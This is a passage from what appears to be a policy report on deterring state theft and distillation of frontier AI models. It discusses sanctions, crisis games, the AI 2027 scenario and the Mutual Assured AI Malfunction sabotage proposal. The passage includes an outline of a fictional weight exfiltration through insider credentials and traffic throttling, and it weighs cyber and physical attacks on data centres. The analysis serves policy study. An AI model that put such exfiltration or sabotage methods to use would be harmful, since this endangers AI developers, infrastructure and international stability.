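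The Entity List's lower standard of proof avoids most of this trouble, but a listing doesn't restrict the copying itself. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in Fortune that export controls did not cover unauthorised distillation at scale. According to CNAS, this is because the Commerce Department doesn't treat cloud computing or a model's answers as controlled items, so an American company might still be allowed to answer a listed company's prompts. An executive order could close this gap quickly, and the proposed Remote Access Security Act would close it by statute.

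Sanctions would also disrupt people who use Chinese models. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer some of these models to their cloud customers, and blocking sanctions would probably force them to stop. Just Security expects only limited disruption from Entity listings and more from the later phases.

China could retaliate, as it did on a small scale in June. After the United States expanded a list of Chinese military companies, Beijing barred exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, to ten American firms (Global Times' *China adds 10 US entities to export control list*, 2026). Two of them, MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, are rare-earth companies.

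Critics also accuse the American developers of hypocrisy, because they trained their models on material scraped from the internet, often without permission. Elon Musk said Anthropic was "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale". Just Security replies that copyright owners can sue in American courts, and that the government has a separate interest in preventing the Chinese military from using copied abilities. That is a reasonable defence of US policy, but it may not persuade allied governments whose own writers and publishers are among those complaining. Sanctions would be weaker without those governments' support.

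### What the episode suggests about American threats

In the earlier deterrence example, a victim had to notice the theft, identify the culprit and then act. American companies and agencies believed they had detected distillation and identified who was responsible, but nearly ten months after Anthropic's first accusations, the government had not publicly completed the third step.

The withheld listing in June is the most informative part of the record. The committee had already approved it, so the evidence and the law were no longer the obstacle. The accusation was also arguably more serious than distillation. A government considering theft could conclude that a coming summit or a trade truce would protect its most important companies.

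The United States did punish other companies that autumn, so it was willing to act in some cases. But Ding's start-up was tiny and Megaspeed is based in Singapore, and neither matters to China as much as Alibaba or DeepSeek does.

Holding back a penalty can also be sensible bargaining, because a government can trade away a sanction it hasn't imposed. The United States did this in 2015. Within weeks of a reported sanctions threat, China promised to stop commercial hacking. In 2026, Anthropic was still reporting large-scale copying attempts about three months after Bessent's threat.

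### How far this applies to stolen weights

The United States might respond more firmly to a theft of weights. Weights are secret files, so they fit the legal definition of a trade secret far better than answers a company sells to millions of customers. A thief would also have to break into a network or recruit an insider, which is harder to excuse than opening accounts under false names.

The accused copiers are companies, whereas an intelligence agency might carry out a theft of weights. Companies have foreign customers and investors to lose, so they should be easier to deter than an agency that has neither. But each company also fears falling behind domestic rivals that keep copying, a problem a government could remove by ordering all of them to stop.

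Nobody knows how much copying there would have been without the threats. Some companies may have decided not to copy because they feared sanctions, and they wouldn't appear in any of these accounts. We also can't tell from the copiers' behaviour how they would react to a penalty they expected to face, since they may have ignored the threats only because they doubted they would be carried out.

Z.AI's case partly tests a penalty that the United States did impose. The company had been on the Entity List for more than a year when, according to the NSA, CISA and FBI, it distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5. The listing didn't stop it, but Commerce had listed the company for helping China's military, so Z.AI had no reason to think that not copying American models would get it off the list, and the United States could not threaten to list it again.

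## Exercises, scenarios and expert proposals: responses stronger than sanctions

A threat of sabotage could in principle deter a state that sanctions can't, because wrecking the computers that run a stolen model takes away part of what the thief wanted. Sabotage is also much more dangerous to carry out than sanctions. No government is publicly known to have faced this choice, so the evidence comes from crisis games, written scenarios and arguments among specialists.

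### RAND's crisis games

In RAND's "Day After AGI" games, players act as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president, and respond to a crisis involving artificial general intelligence (AGI). RAND's researchers have run hundreds of such simulations, according to *"Day After" AGI Games*.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. Players first learn from US intelligence that China's leaders have approved a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company says it has crossed a threshold it considers AGI, and asks the government for support.

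The players had to decide what to risk to avoid losing a race, although nobody steals weights in the published summary. Players who thought the first country to get AGI would keep its advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. Those who worried more about AI's danger to humanity would have given up some advantage over China in return for an understanding with it.

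In the earlier deterrence formula, a small change in a government's beliefs about the race could change the required penalty tenfold. Predd and colleagues saw something similar among players who had all read the same briefing. If Chinese officials reason the same way, those who expect a lasting American advantage will accept more risk to prevent it, and theft is one of the less violent ways to do that. But the players were advising an American president, so the exercise is only indirect evidence about Beijing.

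A longer-running game, Intelligence Rising, led to a similar conclusion. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) drew on 43 sessions over four years and concluded that AI races are destabilising and that international cooperation is crucial to avoiding catastrophe. Their evidence is the experience of the people who ran the sessions, and the game's rules must have shaped what players could do.

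In July 2026 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) tried to avoid relying on Americans to guess what China would do. Its *Red Kraken* describes a Taiwan crisis exercise in which members of two House committees played Washington. An AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations played Beijing. The training material gives the agent some basis in real behaviour, but it can't include undiscovered operations, and none of the known ones is a theft of frontier weights.

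Games like these are good at exposing practical gaps, such as an official who doesn't know whom to call or a response that would take too long to approve. They can't show how likely a theft is, and players who recommend escalation don't face its consequences. RAND's Girven calls the whole policy field "still largely speculative". Lawson (2026) complains in *The Day After 2* that the news media treat a cyber-disaster scenario as evidence of the threat, when it shows only that serious people are worried.

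### The theft in AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. It draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

By mid-2026 in the story, DeepCent is about six months behind. Chinese intelligence thinks it can steal OpenBrain's weights, but perhaps only once, because OpenBrain would notice and tighten its security. China's leaders therefore choose between stealing the current model, Agent-1, and waiting for a better one. They wait, and in February 2027 they steal Agent-2, which OpenBrain has not released.

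In the scenario, an insider's credentials give the thieves control of about 25 servers, and each server leaks about 4% of a three-terabyte file. The thieves keep the flow just under one gigabyte a second per server to avoid an obvious spike in traffic, and they finish in under two hours. If outgoing data were strictly limited to a total of 10 megabits a second, the limit used as an illustration earlier, stealing the same file would take about four weeks.

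In the AI 2027 scenario, Agent-2 triples the speed of OpenBrain's algorithmic research. AI 2027 estimates that better algorithms account for about half of AI progress and extra compute for the rest. If DeepCent's own models already made its algorithmic research 1.5 times as fast, stealing Agent-2 would raise its overall progress from about 1.25 times the normal speed to 2 times, a gain of 60%. The actual gain would be smaller because China has only about 12% of the world's AI compute in the story, so DeepCent could run fewer copies of the model.

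OpenBrain detects the theft almost at once and finds unmistakable signs of a state operation. The president orders cyberattacks on DeepCent, but the attacks do no serious immediate damage because China has moved 40% of its AI compute to a single site and disconnected it from outside networks. Both countries then reposition military forces around Taiwan.

In this story, China expects to be caught and steals the weights anyway. Its leaders worry about losing the chance to steal again and hardly consider punishment in their planning. The story assumes this, so it isn't evidence that real leaders would think the same way. A later scenario on the AI Futures blog, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control*, also has China stealing Agent-2 while more than six months behind. It reuses the same fictional companies and models, so it adds little independent support.

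The conditions for the theft have held up better than a sceptic might have expected.

| | *AI 2027* | Figures reported since |
|---|---|---|
| Security at the leading developer | Level 3 by mid-2026 | At or just below level 3 in December 2026 |
| China's lag | About six months in mid-2026 | Seven months on average from 2023 to 2025 |
| China's share of AI compute | About 12% | 14% of high-end compute |
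| AI's effect on research | Agent-1 can double the pace of algorithmic progress by January 2027 | Anthropic's models improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, probably mostly because of AI |

The last row compares two different quantities. METR measured how fast the models improved on well-specified tasks, while the scenario refers only to algorithms.

*Security Forecast*, a supplement to AI 2027, adapts RAND's five security levels to weight theft. A company reaches a given level if it can robustly stop the matching class of attacker from taking frontier weights in under two months. A theft that took three months therefore wouldn't count against the company, even though it would still erase more than half of a seven-month lead.

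In July 2025 the authors added a year and a half to their median forecast for a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do all of a top company's coding faster and more cheaply than its engineers. That November they said that 2027 had only ever been the most likely single year, and that their medians were somewhat later. A slower timetable gives developers more time to improve their security, but the argument for stealing the model doesn't depend on the year.

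### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a form of deterrence modelled on nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They argued that if one state made a bid for dominance through superintelligence (AI far better than people at almost everything), its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded, and that each state would hold back because it expected this.

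The sabotage could start with covert measures, such as an insider corrupting a training run. If these failed, a rival could openly attack data centres or their power supply, first with cyberattacks and, as a last resort, with missiles. Hendrycks and his co-authors thought the threat already existed, whether or not anyone announced it, because large AI projects are fairly easy to damage. To make it less dangerous, they wanted governments to spell out the steps of escalation, build data centres away from cities and eventually accept inspections.

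MAIM is mainly about a leading state trying to pull further ahead, whereas a thief is usually trying to catch up. The proposal also depends on spying, because a state can't sabotage a project it doesn't know about. A spy with enough access to watch a frontier project may also be able to copy its model. And a state that is behind and can't steal the model might sabotage it instead, so preventing theft could make sabotage more likely.

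### Turning the threat against a thief

The United States could still threaten to disable any computers that ran stolen weights. The state could keep copies of the files in several places, but successful sabotage would deprive it of the chips it needs to run the model, which a fine would not do.

In the earlier invented example, a state in a race gained $100 billion because the weights raised its chance of winning, and only a penalty above $178 billion would deter it. The table shows how the penalty needed falls if the thief expects sabotage to cancel the race gain. The table assumes that sabotage does not change the ordinary value of the weights.

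| Chance that sabotage cancels the race gain | Minimum additional penalty |
|---|---|
| None | $178 billion |
| 25% | $136 billion |
| 50% | $94 billion |
| 90% | $28 billion |

At 90%, the remaining penalty is close to the $26 billion that Chinese buyers might lose if the United States cancelled sales of all the H200 chips it had approved. So a very reliable threat of sabotage could make a realistic economic penalty almost enough to deter theft. At 50%, the thief would still need to fear a loss several times larger.

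Cyberattacks are an unreliable way to retaliate. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, finds that publicly known cyber operations have mostly had tactical effects and fallen short of strategic expectations. Stuxnet, the best-known example, damaged roughly a thousand Iranian centrifuges, but Iran replaced them and went on enriching uranium. Sulmeyer expects AI to make strategic effects easier to achieve, mainly by relieving the shortage of expert hackers. That would strengthen an American threat of cyberattack, but a state that had just stolen a model that excels at hacking could use it to defend its own networks and to retaliate.

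Physical destruction would last longer, particularly in China, which can't freely buy replacements for advanced American chips.

### Objections to threatening sabotage

Critics of MAIM say that nobody knows what would trigger an attack. In a later reply, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja proposed drawing the line at AI that does AI research without people, since this could produce a sudden leap in ability. This is clearer than "a bid for dominance", but companies are automating their research gradually. OpenAI's agents already complete nearly half of the two-to-four-hour tasks that researchers give them, and it is hard to say what percentage would justify an attack. Theft of weights is a clearer line, because the files have either been copied or not. The victim may not discover the theft, though, and it couldn't undo an attack on a state it had wrongly blamed.

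Another objection is that a state could bury its computers or spread them across many sites. Hendrycks and his co-authors answer that this would take years, during which rivals could notice and intervene. That is fairly convincing for a state training a frontier model, which needs enormous data centres, but less so for a thief, who skips that training run. On the earlier estimates, running agents for 5,000 researchers would take at most about 15,500 chips, which a state could divide among ordinary-looking buildings. A hacking campaign might need only 64 chips. Sabotage is most useful if the thief wants to train a successor, because that would require a large, visible site.

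The most serious objection to attacking data centres is the risk of escalation. Proponents hope that clearly stated steps and remote data centres would limit the danger, and Stuxnet didn't start a war. But Stuxnet's target, Iran, had no nuclear weapons, while China has hundreds. The United States also has most of the world's high-end AI compute, so it would have the most to lose if attacks on data centres became normal. The threat might also make China more eager to catch up, because a country that expects an attack on its AI industry has good reason to fear falling behind.

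### A national strategy announced in advance

For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker and colleagues consulted more than 20 leaders and specialists through interviews and a workshop. The participants ranked a national deterrence strategy as the most important measure, but it wasn't among their top six for cost-effectiveness, which included sharing information about incidents. Several of the authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI companies, and the paper identifies recommendations that could bring the company business. Deterrence isn't one of them, so the conflict of interest is less of a concern here than for the paper's advice on testing and audits.

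The proposed strategy would aim to deter sabotage of AI systems as well as theft. That aim is hard to reconcile with MAIM, because a government that threatens to attack foreign data centres will have trouble persuading others that data centres are off limits.

Hendrycks and his co-authors want governments to spell out the steps of escalation, but how much a government should announce probably depends on the penalty. It can safely be specific about modest measures that it is willing to take every time. If it specifically threatens an air strike and the theft happens anyway, it will have to either go to war or break its promise.

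A commitment would be easiest to believe if the government had already prepared to carry it out. The more aggressive players in Two Moonshots wanted a faster response than normal procedures allow, and approving a plan beforehand would remove some of the delay. For example, officials could draft the sanctions orders now and write a theft clause into every chip licence, so that cancelling the licences wouldn't require a new decision during a crisis.

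China would still judge the promise by what the United States had done before, such as holding back the approved listing of DeepSeek in June 2026. If a new strategy named weight theft, the United States might overcome that reputation by first punishing a smaller offence, quickly and against a company that mattered to Beijing. A public threat of sabotage would probably add less credibility, because the United States is unlikely to risk a war when it wouldn't risk a trade truce.

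### Comparing the responses

| Response | Harm to the thief | Speed | Reversibility | Risk to the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the agency and expelling its officers | Small, though it can disrupt later spying | Days after attribution | High | Expulsions in return |
| Sanctions and lost chip sales | Possibly tens of billions of dollars | Weeks with a plan, often years without one | Fairly high, though lost customers may not return | Lost exports and a cut-off of rare earths |
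| Covert cyberattack on data centres | Perhaps weeks or months of delay | Quick only with access gained beforehand | Low for damaged equipment and lost work | Similar attacks on American data centres |
| Physical attack on data centres | Perhaps years of delay | Days | None | War with a nuclear power |

The entries for sabotage are rough judgements, since nobody has publicly attacked a frontier AI project in either way.

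Only the two sabotage options directly reduce what a state in a race gains from the model, and they carry the worst risks. They also have to come early, because if the thief has already used the model for six months to speed up its research, destroying the computers won't remove what its researchers have learned. To be able to act within days, a government would have to break into the rival's data centres long before any theft. The rival might discover the intrusion and mistake it for the start of an attack.
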